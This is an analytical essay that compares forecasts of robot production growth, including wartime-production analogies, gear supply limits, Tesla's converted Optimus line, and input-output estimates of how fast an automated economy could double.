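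The humanoid trend is the fastest and the least reliable. Going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million, and most buyers so far want humanoids for research or marketing. If humanoid production kept doubling every six months, it would reach 16 million a year in 2030 without any demand shock. Denain and Rivière trust the quadruped trend more because customers buy quadrupeds for inspection and security work.

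Factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11% more than the year before, according to the International Federation of Robotics release *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). The federation expects 806,000 installations in 2029, which would mean growth of 7% to 8% a year, or a doubling time of nine to ten years.

Nobody has an exact count of humanoids. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* matches Epoch's number, but TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026) reports that the research firm Omdia counted only about 13,000. The gap between estimates widened in 2026. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) puts shipments in the first half of the year at over 22,000. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid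 Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports another count of 19,100, along with a Chinese industry group's claim that Chinese makers alone shipped more than 30,000.

Counterpoint's counts are the easiest to compare with Epoch's trend because they start from the same 2025 figure. A doubling every six months would mean about 64,000 humanoids in 2026. IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026) reported that makers shipped over 16,000 in the third quarter and over 38,000 in the first nine months. They would need to ship about 26,000 more in the fourth quarter to stay on the trend. The third quarter was about 45% above the average quarter in the first half, which implies a doubling time of roughly eight months. Denain and Rivière expected such a slowdown and assumed a doubling time of nine months by the end of 2027, though one quarter of data from one research firm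 is weak evidence.

Few of these robots do useful work. According to Counterpoint Research, over 60% went to entertainment, research and training-data collection in the first half of 2026. Only 13%, or just under 3,000 robots, went to manufacturing, and most factory and warehouse projects were still trials. Makers are therefore learning to build humanoids in quantity before anyone has shown that the robots can replace many workers.

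### What past demand shocks suggest

Denain and Rivière use two methods to estimate what would happen after a demand shock. One is to take earlier cases in which a war suddenly raised demand for complicated goods, and compare how fast yearly production was growing before and after each shock. A multiplier of 2 means that production doubled in a year. The last column of this table shows what yearly humanoid production would be if it started at 200,000 and grew at the rate in the "after" column for three years. That column isn't from Epoch.

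| Case | Yearly multiplier before | Yearly multiplier after | Ratio | Humanoids a year after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 4.4 million |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 | 18 million |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 | 1.4 million |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 | 20 million |
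| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 | 0.5 million |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1 million |

From the cases they consider most comparable, Denain and Rivière conclude that a shock multiplies the yearly multiplier itself by 1.4 to 2.2. They then apply this to robots:

production after three years = starting production × (old multiplier × acceleration)³

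They expect humanoid production to reach about 200,000 a year by the end of 2027. Production that doubles every nine months grows about 2.5-fold a year, so a shock at that point would raise yearly growth to between 3.5-fold and 5.5-fold. Three years of such growth would bring production to roughly 9 to 34 million humanoids a year, which they report as 10 to 30 million by the end of 2030. The same method gives doubling times of 5 to 8 months for quadrupeds and 10 to 16 months for drones, arms and wheeled robots.

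The method's weak point is that it speeds up growth that is already fast. American fighter production was rising by only 25% a year before the shock, so it had plenty of room to accelerate. The top humanoid growth rate, 5.5 times a year, is higher than anything in the table. It seems safer to use the growth rates that wartime industries reached, as in the last column. The Second World War cases then give about 1.4 to 20 million humanoids a year, and the two recent cases give a million or fewer.

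The drone row's growth of 32% a year is hard to reconcile with Denain and Rivière's statement that production of these drones rose from small workshops to over 2 million a year. Their multiplier is close to the growth they report for drones of all kinds, so it may not be specific to the ones used in the war.

It isn't clear whether wartime cases are too optimistic or too pessimistic a guide to robot production. Governments at war can order whole industries to change what they make. But a robot that could do most manual jobs would be worth far more than the products made in those cases, so manufacturers would have strong reasons to solve supply problems quickly.

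### Factories and the people in them

Epoch's other method starts from what a manufacturer would need. In China, a new factory can take as little as six to nine months to build, though 10 to 12 is more common. Tesla's Shanghai plant took eight months from groundbreaking to its first trial cars. In most Western countries, a new plant takes two years or more, but converting an existing American car plant can take six to ten months. After a shock at the end of 2027, companies would therefore spend much of 2028 building factories, leaving about two years of full-speed humanoid production before the end of 2030.

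Denain and Rivière estimate that making ten million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory space, which they compare to 20 of Tesla's largest plants. They base this on RoboFab, a 70,000-square-foot humanoid factory that belongs to the American company Agility. RoboFab makes only 150 to 500 robots a year at present, but its target is 10,000. They assume it will reach 60% of that target, or about 0.09 humanoids per square foot a year. Car plants produce about 0.1 cars per square foot a year.

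About 40,000 people could build those plants, at 2,000 per plant. Another 40,000 to 120,000 would run them, based on staffing at battery and car factories. The estimate for running them may be much too low. RoboFab plans to have 500 staff, and 110 million square feet staffed at the same density would need nearly 800,000 people. Denain and Rivière mention that RoboFab's staffing implies a higher number, but they expect larger factories to need fewer people per robot. None of these figures includes the people who make the parts.

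Still, even 800,000 workers is a small number for an industry that would make ten million robots a year. Most of the jobs don't require advanced skills, and people could train for them while the factories were being built. A shortage of assembly workers is unlikely to hold up production at this scale.

### The parts that would run out

Most robot parts are plentiful. Manufacturers make about 7 billion cameras a year, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of them. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, sets of gears between a motor and a joint. A motor spins fast but with little turning force, and the reducer trades speed for force so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. A humanoid has 20 to 40 reducers.

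Denain and Rivière divide the world's yearly production of each part by the number that one robot needs. For planetary reducers, which carry the load in joints such as the hip, this gives:

3 million reducers a year / 6 per humanoid = 500,000 humanoids a year

Cycloidal reducers, common in elbows, have the same limit (2 million a year at four per robot). The supply of strain wave gears, a third kind, would be enough for about a million humanoids. These are the limits if robots get the whole world supply of these gears, so the real limits are lower unless other users go without.

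Reducers are easier to make than computer chips. They don't need clean rooms, and Chinese suppliers are already expanding and accepting lower profits. Denain and Rivière think production could at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 without any shock. With one, they consider a 10- to 30-fold increase plausible, which would be enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. They then arrive at these yearly rates of production for the end of 2030:

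| Robot type | Clearly achievable | Plausible | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | more than 15 million, if things go unusually well |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

The forecast for humanoids is mostly a forecast of reducer production. The range of 5 to 15 million is 10 to 30 times the present ceiling. That multiple is a judgment, but not an outlandish one, since it means production would grow by a factor of 2.2 to 3.1 a year, and American fighter production grew by a factor of 2.8. Suppliers of other parts would have to keep up too. The present supply of torque sensors and precise position sensors is enough for only 1.25 million humanoids a year, and the supply of planetary roller screws is enough for 1.5 million, although public data on these parts is scarce and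 the true figures may be higher.

The demand shock adds less than one might expect. Even without it, if humanoid production kept doubling every nine months from 200,000 a year at the end of 2027, it would reach 3.2 million a year by the end of 2030, slightly above the "clearly achievable" range. To reach 5 to 10 million by then, production would have to double every six and a half to eight months.

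Hands are a bigger problem for the estimate. Epoch's calculation uses a fairly cheap humanoid with simple hands, but the scenario begins with robots that can do most manual tasks. Tesla is building much more complicated hands, each with roughly 50 motorized joints by Epoch's count, and Denain and Rivière say that such designs could require three or more times as many reducers per robot. If that were true of every kind of reducer, present supply would cover only about 170,000 robots a year. They argue that warehouses and light manufacturing don't need very dexterous hands, and that good software has already achieved precise work with simple grippers. Their argument is reasonable for the first few million robots, but less so for robots meant to take over most manual work.

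### Tesla's converted car line

Tesla is now running a rough test of how fast a car factory can switch to making humanoids. It stopped making its Model S and Model X cars in Fremont, California, in early May 2026 and used the space for its humanoid, Optimus. Lambert (2026) wrote in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize*, citing The Information, that production rose from a few dozen robots a week in the second quarter to several hundred a week in August. In October, Tesla announced the first production-quality robots from its new high-volume line. According to Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves*, the company had cleared the old car line in 46 days and designed the new one to make a million robots a year.

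The first robots from the new line thus came less than six months after the last cars, slightly faster than Epoch's range for conversions. Full production will take much longer. Tesla's CEO, Elon Musk, now expects large-scale production around the fourth quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla's Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (2026). Tesla's goal is 20,000 robots a week. If it was making about 500 a week in August 2026, production would have to double about every three months to reach that goal by the fourth quarter of 2027.

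Getting parts is the main difficulty. On Tesla's second-quarter earnings call, Musk said that "there is no supply chain" for Optimus, so the company has had to create one or make the parts itself. *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026) reports from the third-quarter call that the robot has about 10,000 parts and that the slowest one to arrive limits how fast the whole line can run. The hands are still the hardest part to build. *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026) also mentions limited supplies of rare-earth magnets from China, a problem that a new factory in California would not solve.

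If Tesla reached 20,000 a week by the end of 2027, it would be making about a million humanoids a year, five times what Denain and Rivière expect from the whole world by then. Their starting point would then be far too low. But Tesla has not published its current production, and Lambert reports that it keeps most of the robots for testing, training and data collection.

### A billion robots a year from car factories

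Todd made a much more optimistic estimate in January 2025. In Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, the starting point is the total weight of the cars that the world makes:

90 million cars × 1,500 kg = 135 billion kg a year

135 billion kg / 80 kg per robot × 50% = about 840 million robots a year

The 50% allows for capacity that companies would lose in the conversion. Todd rounds the result to a billion and thinks the world might reach that number in under five years, since car companies switched to making planes and tanks within a few years in the Second World War. He calls these order-of-magnitude estimates and says the process could take much longer. The estimates leave out any help from AI.

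He expects there to be enough demand. A humanoid cost about $100,000 when he wrote. If the cost fell by 20% with each doubling of production, as it has for solar energy, a thousandfold increase in production would bring it down to about $10,000, or about $0.40 an hour over three years of continuous work. A LessWrong commenter on *How quickly could robots scale up* objected that repairs for machines running around the clock would cost a lot, perhaps more than twice their purchase price every year. Even then, the robot and its repairs would cost about $3 an hour, well below an American laborer's wage.

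The disagreement with Epoch is therefore about supply. Part of it arises because Todd allows five years, while Epoch's scenario covers only three. If production grew from Epoch's plausible range of 5 to 10 million for another two years, at the rate that American production of fighters or tanks grew, it would reach about 40 to 200 million. A billion is still 5 to 25 times that.

Todd's use of weight accounts for much of the rest. By his figures, a factory could make about nine robots in place of each car. Epoch estimates that a humanoid needs slightly more floor space than a car, so converting every car factory in the world would yield only about 80 million robots a year. Tesla's plans are closer to Todd's ratio. The company hopes to replace its Model S and Model X lines, whose capacity it used to list as 100,000 cars a year, with production of ten times as many robots. If it succeeds, Epoch's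 estimate of the floor space each robot needs will look much too high.

Weight is also a poor guide to how hard something is to make. Readers pointed out that a humanoid has far more motors and joints per kilogram than a car, and Todd agreed he should have included a factor of two for this. He also accepted that people would keep buying cars, but replied that converting half the factories would still give half a billion robots. He had seen another suggestion that batteries for a billion robots a year would take ten times the world's current lithium production. One reader of his blog thought that precise, many-jointed machines would take 20 years to go from the laboratory to mass production.

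The five-year schedule is also faster than the wartime record. Going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion in five years means tenfold growth every year. Kokotajlo guessed at a similar rate based on wartime aircraft production, but Todd replied that aircraft production hadn't quite grown that fast. American synthetic rubber production, the fastest case in Epoch's table, grew by a factor of 4.65 a year. At that rate, the same increase in robot production would take seven and a half years. It would take 17 years in Todd's slower case, in which car factories can't be converted and production doubles each year.

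Converted factories would also need far more of some parts than the car industry makes. Building a billion humanoids a year, with six planetary reducers in each, would take 6 billion reducers a year, or 2,000 times what the world makes now. To reach that in five years, suppliers would have to multiply their output by about 4.6 every year. The American rubber industry grew about that fast during the war, but it started from almost nothing and had massive government funding.

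## Which limits on robot production would AI direction loosen?

In Epoch's forecast, factories and gears mostly limit robot production, and labor hardly limits it at all. AI direction would make workers more productive, but a tenfold rise in labor productivity does not give tenfold output from a fixed stock of machines, which is a serious objection to the tenfold gain. If a machine needs ten minutes to grind a gear, a worker who loads it faster gets few extra gears out of it.

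How much it does give depends on how easily labor can replace machines. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If labor and machines start out equally important, a standard formula is:

output = [0.5 × machines^r + 0.5 × labor^r]^(1/r), where elasticity = 1 / (1 − r)

At an elasticity of zero, every machine needs a fixed amount of labor and any more is useless. At one, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas version. The table shows what happens if the effective amount of labor rises tenfold and nobody adds any machines:

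| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in output |
|---|---|
| 0 | none |
| 0.5 | 1.8x |
| 1 | 3.2x |
| 2 | 4.3x |

At an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited labor would at most double output. The elasticity is probably low in the first year or two, before firms can install different machines.

The table somewhat understates the gain implied by Forethought's estimate because it counts the whole tenfold gain as extra labor. A better-run firm also gets more out of its machines, which break down less and make fewer faulty parts. If Forethought's firm factor of three applied to machines as well as people, only the other factors (2 × 2) would count as extra labor, and the Cobb-Douglas total would be 3 × 4^0.5, or 6. That is probably too high, since leading firms also have better machines.

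### Running machines for more hours

The objection is weaker because many machines are idle much of the time. *Using the Survey of Plant Capacity to Measure Capital Utilization* (Gorodnichenko and Shapiro, 2011) examines US Census Bureau data on factory operating hours. By some measures, US manufacturing equipment runs only 55 of the 168 hours in a week. If a plant like that ran around the clock at the same hourly pace, it would make about three times as much (168 / 55 = 3.1).

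Machines need maintenance, so 150 hours a week is a more realistic limit for many plants. The figure of 55 hours is also at the low end of the possible measures. Plants with expensive equipment have a stronger reason to keep it running, and they would gain less:

| Present hours a week | Gain from running 168 hours | Gain from running 150 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | 3.1x | 2.7x |
| 80 | 2.1x | 1.9x |
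| 120 | 1.4x | 1.25x |

Only the 55-hour figure comes from the research. The other rows are illustrations, but a plant full of precision gear grinders probably belongs in one of those rows.

The Federal Reserve defines capacity as the most a plant can sustain on a realistic work schedule, so a plant that normally runs one shift can be close to full capacity and still stand empty all night. The official utilization rate therefore seems to leave much less room to raise output. FRED's *Capacity Utilization* shows that American manufacturers used 75.8% of their capacity in the second quarter of 2026, so reaching 100% would raise output by only 32%. The Federal Reserve's *Industrial Production and Capacity Utilization* (2026) gives the high for the boom of 1994–95 as 84.6%, only about 12% above the present rate.

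The Census Bureau collects the underlying data from a sample of about 7,500 plants. *About the Quarterly Survey of Plant Capacity Utilization (QPC)* explains that managers report their actual production, what they could produce at full capacity, and what they could produce in a national emergency. The Defense Department uses the answers to judge whether industry could meet demand in a crisis. The survey is voluntary, and the Census Bureau's *Methodology* puts the usual response rate at 40% to 45%. The full-capacity and emergency figures are also managers' own estimates, and a manager who has never run a night shift may not know what problems it would cause.

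A two- to threefold gain from longer hours therefore looks possible in some plants, though not in those that already run continuously. Running a plant for 150 hours instead of 55 would take nearly three times as many hours of labor. AI direction could help a great deal by letting novices work the night shift without an experienced supervisor, so extra workers would be useful even without new machines.

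This gain shouldn't be multiplied by Forethought's workforce factor, because the extra workers would be the ones staffing the extra shifts. The data are also American, while much of the robot industry is in China, where factories may already run longer hours.

### Workers and training

By Epoch's figures, building and staffing plants for 10 million humanoids a year would take roughly 80,000 to 160,000 people. American manufacturing alone employs nearly 13 million, so the higher number is a little over 1% of that workforce. At the much higher staffing level Agility plans for its own factory, the total would be about 6%. If AI direction tripled these workers' productivity, robot makers would need fewer of them, but they would make more robots only if a shortage of workers had been limiting production.

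The number of workers would matter more at Todd's figure of a billion robots a year. Building and staffing the plants would take 8 to 16 million people at Epoch's ratio, and staffing alone would take nearly 80 million at Agility's planned density. Neither estimate includes the people who make the parts.

Todd made a similar point about robot workers when he discussed his estimate with readers. He doubted that they would have a large effect at first, since there are already plenty of people to hire, but thought it might become hard to find enough people later. By then, however, robots might be doing much of the assembly, so fewer people might be needed.

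Faster training helps little, because people can train while the factory is being built. If an AI coach cut their training from six months to one, the factory would still open on the same day.

The people who install the equipment are an exception. Denain and Rivière consider the production line a bigger part of the job than the building around it, because the precision equipment has to be installed and tested and the manufacturing process developed. Few people have done this for a robot factory, and each can work at only one site at a time. An AI system could guide ordinary electricians and mechanics through the same work at a hundred sites at once. This may be the most valuable use of AI instruction during a rapid expansion.

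### Designing and building factories

An AI system could design a factory in days, order the equipment that takes longest to arrive first, and spot when two crews need the same crane at the same time. It could also write a permit application overnight, but an official would still have to approve it. It couldn't make concrete harden much faster or deliver a transformer that the manufacturer hasn't finished.

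Most Western factories take over a year longer to build than the fastest Chinese ones, which gives some idea of how much time better organization might save. Concrete hardens at the same speed in both places, so most of the difference must come from things like regulation, experienced crews and nearby suppliers. AI direction could make up for some of these disadvantages. It would probably save less time in China, where the best projects have less slack. Conversions of existing factories also have less slack. Ford converted a 3-million-square-foot plant in Louisville from gasoline to electric vehicles in eight to ten months without AI direction.

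Building factories faster raises robot production more when several rounds of factories have to be built in sequence. Suppose robot production doubles every seven months and AI direction cuts the time to build a factory from nine months to four and a half. If this shortens only one round of construction, production at any later date is 2^(4.5/7), or about 1.6 times, what it would have been. If it shortens three rounds, each of which has to wait for the one before, the saving is 13.5 months and production is 3.8 times as high. An estimate that treats AI direction only as a one-time gain in output leaves out the effect of these time savings.

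### Suppliers and parts

A single late part can hold up a whole production line, and an AI system that tracked the stock at every supplier could spot shortages months ahead. Denain and Rivière say Chinese robot makers, suppliers and customers improve their products faster than their scattered Japanese competitors because they work in the same industrial clusters. AI coordination might give scattered firms some of this advantage, but sample parts would still have to travel, and rival companies might not want to share their order books.

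Redesigning the robot could help more. If engineers halved the number of scarce gears in each humanoid, the same gear supply would be enough for twice as many. Denain and Rivière think that producing more than 15 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 would probably require austere designs without very dexterous hands. Such redesigns are a benefit of AI engineering and would not require AI systems to instruct factory workers. Forecasts of this period tend to combine this benefit with that of AI-directed labor.

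Readers who discussed Todd's estimate suggested that the first useful robots could be fairly crude. They might need frequent charging, do some tasks at half speed and wear out after a year. Cruder robots would be easier to make, but if they lasted one year instead of three, factories would have to make three times as many to keep the same number at work.

The capacity of the plants that make components is the hardest limit to loosen. Making ten million humanoids a year would require about 20 times as many planetary reducers as the world makes now. Even if AI-directed workers tripled the output of existing plants, which is about the most that longer hours could achieve, output would have to rise nearly a further sevenfold. That would require new plants with new gear-cutting machines, and the companies that make those machines would have to expand too.

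Tripling reducer output at the start would still save about 1.1 years (ln 3 / ln 2.7) if production would otherwise grow 2.7-fold a year, a rate within the range Epoch considers plausible after a demand shock.

### Moving existing industry into robots

The robot industry is so small that converting other factories could add more output than making its own workers more productive. A tenfold productivity gain would raise the 200,000 humanoids a year that Epoch expects at the end of 2027 to 2 million. Converting a tenth of the world's car factories would add about 8 million a year, based on Epoch's floor-space estimate, even if their workers became no more productive. Without more gears, production would fall far short of either figure.

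The Federal Reserve (2025) found that American light-vehicle plants entered 2025 running well below their historical highs, so they could use spare capacity to make some robots without making fewer cars. The car industry might also help make gears, since automatic transmissions contain planetary gears, although those in robot joints generally have to be more precise.

An AI system could choose which factories to convert and plan the work, but the factories' owners would have to agree. Todd expected robot makers to earn profit margins of 90% to 99% at first, which would persuade most owners. He added that incentives and coordination were probably stronger in the Second World War, so a profit-driven conversion could be slower.

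Car companies could convert their factories without AI direction, as Tesla is doing now. A forecast that credits AI with every robot from a converted plant therefore overstates AI's effect. It should credit AI only with the extra speed and with the factories that owners would not otherwise have converted.

### Forecasts with a superintelligence in charge

The boldest estimates assume that a superintelligence, an AI system far better than any human at every cognitive task, manages the whole expansion. In a reply to Todd, Kokotajlo thought the world could go from 10,000 humanoids a year to a billion in about one year if superintelligences were involved at every level and governments waived regulations. He guessed that people working alone would take five years.

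He described how the expansion might start. The AI would study data from companies such as Tesla, Boston Dynamics and Ford, and within a week would produce a plan to refit existing factories. The refit would take six months. The factories would then make about a million slightly improved robots a year, a hundredfold increase.

Kokotajlo supports the speed estimate by comparing SpaceX with its rival Blue Origin. SpaceX seems to him to work about five times as fast, so he argues that physical bottlenecks can't be severe enough to rule out a gain of that size. He expects a superintelligence to be at least as far ahead of Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, as Musk is ahead of typical competitors. Todd agreed that another fivefold speedup sounded plausible.

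The comparison is some evidence that management matters, even when companies face similar physical limits. But it covers only two companies, one of them famous for being unusually fast. Rocket makers also build in small numbers, so we can't infer from their record how quickly a gear supplier could increase its output a thousandfold. Kokotajlo admitted that he was hand-waving about the biases in his estimate.

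Kokotajlo's timetable is harder to believe after the first six months. Production would have to grow from a million robots a year to a billion in the next six months, which means ten doublings of about 18 days each. Companies could avoid these successive doublings by refitting thousands of factories in parallel and opening them all at once, but the supply of gears would still have to grow about 2,000-fold. The six-month refit is a guess with a plausible mechanism, but Kokotajlo didn't explain how companies would get the parts for a billion robots.

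*AI 2027* describes a more restrained build-out. Its special economic zones are producing a million robots a month about a year after the AI becomes superintelligent in December 2027. The zones use most of their new manufacturing capacity to build more capacity. In the scenario's notes, Kokotajlo and Lifland write that factories convert about five times as fast as in the Second World War. They call this a "reasonable guess" for a million superintelligences and say they are very uncertain.

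The scenario's million robots a month is 12 million a year, slightly more than Epoch considers plausible three years after a demand shock. If all were humanoids and production started from Epoch's 200,000 a year, it would have to rise 60-fold in a year. That rise would take about four years at the growth rate of American fighter production during the war, and about 2.7 years at that of synthetic rubber. The scenario would be less extreme if many of the robots were simpler machines such as robotic arms, of which the world already makes over half a million a year.

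The zones' economy would double in about a year if they had to supply everything themselves, and faster if they traded with the human economy. Kokotajlo and Lifland think trade would matter most at the beginning, when the robot economy still depended on outside supplies and there was plenty of existing equipment to take over. They expect human-run mines to provide raw materials until AI systems have found new deposits and developed better ways to extract them.

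The doubling time is based on a rough calculation. Tesla's Shanghai factory makes about 750,000 cars a year, with a total weight of about 1.5 million tons. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate the factory's own weight by comparing it with the Empire State Building, which weighs 365,000 tons and has about 60% as much floor area. At the same weight per square foot, the factory would weigh about 600,000 tons, so it produces its own weight in cars in around five months.

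The calculation leaves out the steel mills and parts suppliers, which do much of the work of making a car. An economy that copied itself would have to reproduce those and their machines too. The Shanghai factory also has human managers, so the comparison can't measure how much AI direction would add.

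## How fast could robots multiply once they do the physical work?

Forethought makes a similar comparison in dollars instead of tons. It estimates how long robots would take to double in number if machines were no better than today's but AI systems could control them as well as people control their own bodies. Its two estimates are both about a year. Both formulas in the note are inverted, and its figures for American manufacturing are in billions of dollars when they should be in trillions. Neither error affects the answers, and the formulas below are corrected.

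### Factories that build factories

One estimate compares what factories are worth with what they produce:

doubling time = value of physical capital / value added per year

$5.4 trillion / $2.6 trillion ≈ 2.1 years

A factory's value added is the value of its output minus the cost of the materials and parts used to make it. American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022, using buildings and equipment worth $5.4 trillion. If all of the value they added took the form of new buildings and equipment, they would need about two years to double what they have now.

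The division leaves out what the new factories would produce before the two years were up. At a continuous growth rate of 2.6 / 5.4, or 0.48 a year, the doubling time is 0.693 / 0.48, or 1.4 years. But some of the output would have to replace worn-out equipment. If 8% of the capital wore out each year (an illustrative figure), growth would fall to 0.40 a year and the doubling time would be 1.7 years. The two-year estimate is therefore a bit long, but close.

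Forethought then adjusts the figure for construction delays, which would slow growth slightly. Some output would also have to go into robots to replace the human workers, but Forethought expects round-the-clock operation to more than make up for this. After these adjustments, the estimate is still about two years. It falls to "roughly 1 year or less" because Forethought assumes AI systems would run factories much better than people do, which might cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four.

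None of these adjustments accounts for what the factories make. Much of American manufacturing produces things like food and medicine, and a cheese factory can't make machine tools. The $5.4 trillion also leaves out the capital of the mines, power stations and railways that factories depend on.

### Robots that pay for themselves

The other estimate compares the cost of a humanoid robot with the value of its work:

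doubling time = cost of a robot / value of its yearly work

$100,000 / $240,000 ≈ 0.42 years, or 5 months

Forethought starts from an American manual worker's pay of about $40,000 a year. It multiplies this by three because a robot can work day and night, and by two because AI would make the robot more productive than an average worker. For the robot's cost, Forethought uses a round number from a range of $30,000 to $150,000. The full range would give doubling times of 1.5 to 7.5 months.

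A robot can earn its cost in five months only if somebody already owns a factory that can build the next one. The price of a robot includes a charge for the factory, which the maker might spread over ten years. If the number of robots doubled every year, the number of factories would have to double too, and one year's production would have to cover costs that ten years' production covers now. Forethought therefore multiplies this part of the cost by ten years divided by the doubling time. It doesn't estimate how large this part is. If it is a share c of the robot's cost, the doubling time T (in years) solves:

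$240,000 × T = $100,000 × (1 − c + c × 10 / T)

| Share of the robot's cost that pays for factories and machines | Doubling time if yearly work is worth $240,000 | Doubling time if it is worth $120,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 years | 1.4 years |
| 30% | 1.3 years | 1.9 years |
| 50% | 1.6 years | 2.3 years |

The right-hand column removes the factor of two for better-than-average work. That factor is based on the study of academic publishing that Forethought misread, so the right-hand column is probably safer.

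Building quickly also raises the cost, since robots could double in five months only if builders finished new factories in weeks. With both corrections, Forethought estimates a doubling time of one to two years. It then suggests that human engineers and managers might account for half of a robot's cost, and that AI would do their work almost for free. This lowers the estimate to about a year or less. Forethought gives this method less weight than the comparison of factories.

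The note's main text puts the initial doubling time "on the order of a year", but its appendix ends with "on the order of a few years". The longer figure comes right after an argument that real doubling times should be at the shorter end, because people would help and existing factories could switch to making robots. It also follows a remark that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled about every two years. The note doesn't explain the difference. Both of its methods give about two years if AI doesn't make factories or robots more productive, and about one year if it does.

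### Counting AI direction again

The two- to fourfold cut is a reduced version of Forethought's sixfold gain from workers and firms. Forethought already applied the full gain to the period of AI-directed human labor, and here it applies the same idea again to factories without people.

This isn't necessarily double counting. The gain is one-time while people do the physical work, but once factories can make their own robot workers, the growth rate depends on how much the economy produces per dollar of capital. If better management gets twice as much out of the same machines, growth doubles and stays doubled.

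But the gain should be smaller the second time. Forethought's sixfold gain includes a factor of two for workers, which is hard to justify in a fully automated factory because it comes from instructing people and there would be none. That leaves the factor of three for firms. If AI closed half of that gap, output per machine would rise by a factor of about 1.7 and the doubling time would fall from 2.1 years to 1.2. If AI achieved only the 17% gain from the consulting experiment in India, the doubling time would be 1.8 years. A fourfold cut in the doubling time would require automated factories to outperform average ones by more than today's best factories do. A very capable AI might manage this by redesigning the machines, but the estimate is supposed to hold physical technology fixed.

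### Binder's input-output method

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, includes the mines and power stations in his estimate. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) combines the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 398 industries buys from the others, with data on how much equipment each industry needs and how fast that equipment wears out. From these, Binder calculates the maximum self-reproduction rate, the fastest rate at which an automated economy can grow if it reinvests all its output. Economists also call this the von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician John von Neumann.

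A hypothetical economy with two industries shows how the calculation works. One industry makes machines, the other makes steel, and robots that cost nothing do all the work.

1. Find what each industry uses up. Making 100 machines a year takes 40 tons of steel. The steel industry uses a fifth of its own steel, so it has to make 50 tons to deliver 40.
2. Count the equipment. Suppose it takes 100 machines to make 100 new machines a year, and another 100 to make 50 tons of steel. The economy then needs 200 machines.
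3. Subtract wear. If a tenth of the machines wear out each year, 20 of the 100 new machines replace old ones and 80 are additions.
4. Divide the additions by the stock. Growth is 80 / 200, or 0.40 a year, and the doubling time is 0.693 / 0.40, or 1.7 years.

Both industries have to grow together. An economy with too few steel mills couldn't reach 0.40 until it had built more. The real economy is far from the right proportions and would need several years to reach them.

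With hundreds of industries, each one's needs depend on all the others, so Binder solves for the proportions and the growth rate together. In simplified notation:

x = Ax + Dx + gKx

Here x lists the yearly output of every industry. For each unit of output, A gives the goods that industries use up, D the equipment that wears out and K the equipment they need. A theorem about matrices guarantees one set of positive output proportions in which every industry grows at the same rate, g, which is the fastest rate the economy can sustain.

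The complications change the growth rate in the two-industry example. If the robots cost as much as 20 machines, the economy needs the equivalent of 220 machines to produce the same output, and growth falls from 0.40 to about 0.35. If robots are free but new machines wait half a year before they enter service, capital sits idle and growth falls to about 0.34. If each machine runs twice as many hours without wearing out faster, 100 machines are enough and growth rises to 0.90.

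### What Binder finds

Binder's results depend heavily on how many hours the factories run. "Emergency" operation means working around the clock, as in a war, with realistic stops for maintenance.

| Yearly growth rate after including | Present hours | Emergency operation | 168 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labor | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
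| Higher mining and fuel costs | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Construction and delivery lags | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Household consumption | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

Binder expects an automated economy to operate between the last two columns. Growth before household consumption would then be 0.59 to 0.95 a year, which means doubling every 9 to 14 months. The upper figure is a theoretical maximum, which assumes that machines never stop and that they age at the same speed however hard they work. If wear rose in proportion to output, the highest growth rates would be about nine percentage points lower.

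The lags in the table average one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Builders commit materials gradually during construction, so the average lag is about half the building time, and a six-month lag means a factory takes a year to build. This seems fair, since most factories now take one to two years and robot crews could work at night.

People would also want to consume some of the output. Binder uses a standard economic model in which a planner weighs consumption now against more consumption later. Doubling then takes about 2.2 to 1.2 years. The growth rates in that row are a little over half those in the row above, so the planner reinvests a little over half of what the economy could. Binder suspects that rivalry would push the share higher. If two countries start with equal production and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half, the first produces twice as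 much as the second after about two years.

Robots have surprisingly little effect on Binder's results. Binder assumes a robot costs $30,000 and, by working nearly all the time, does the work of about four people. At a wage of $30 an hour, it would pay for itself in six weeks. Yet the economy takes around a year to double, because it mostly has to build other things. In the fastest-growing economy, robot manufacturing would be 1.4% of output, while construction would be 19.5% and machinery 17.1%. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much, growth in emergency operation would fall from 0.79 to 0.46, so even expensive robots would not prevent rapid growth. Forethought bases its figure of five months on the price of a robot, which is a good reason to distrust it, because the factories around a robot can take much longer to pay for themselves than the robot does.

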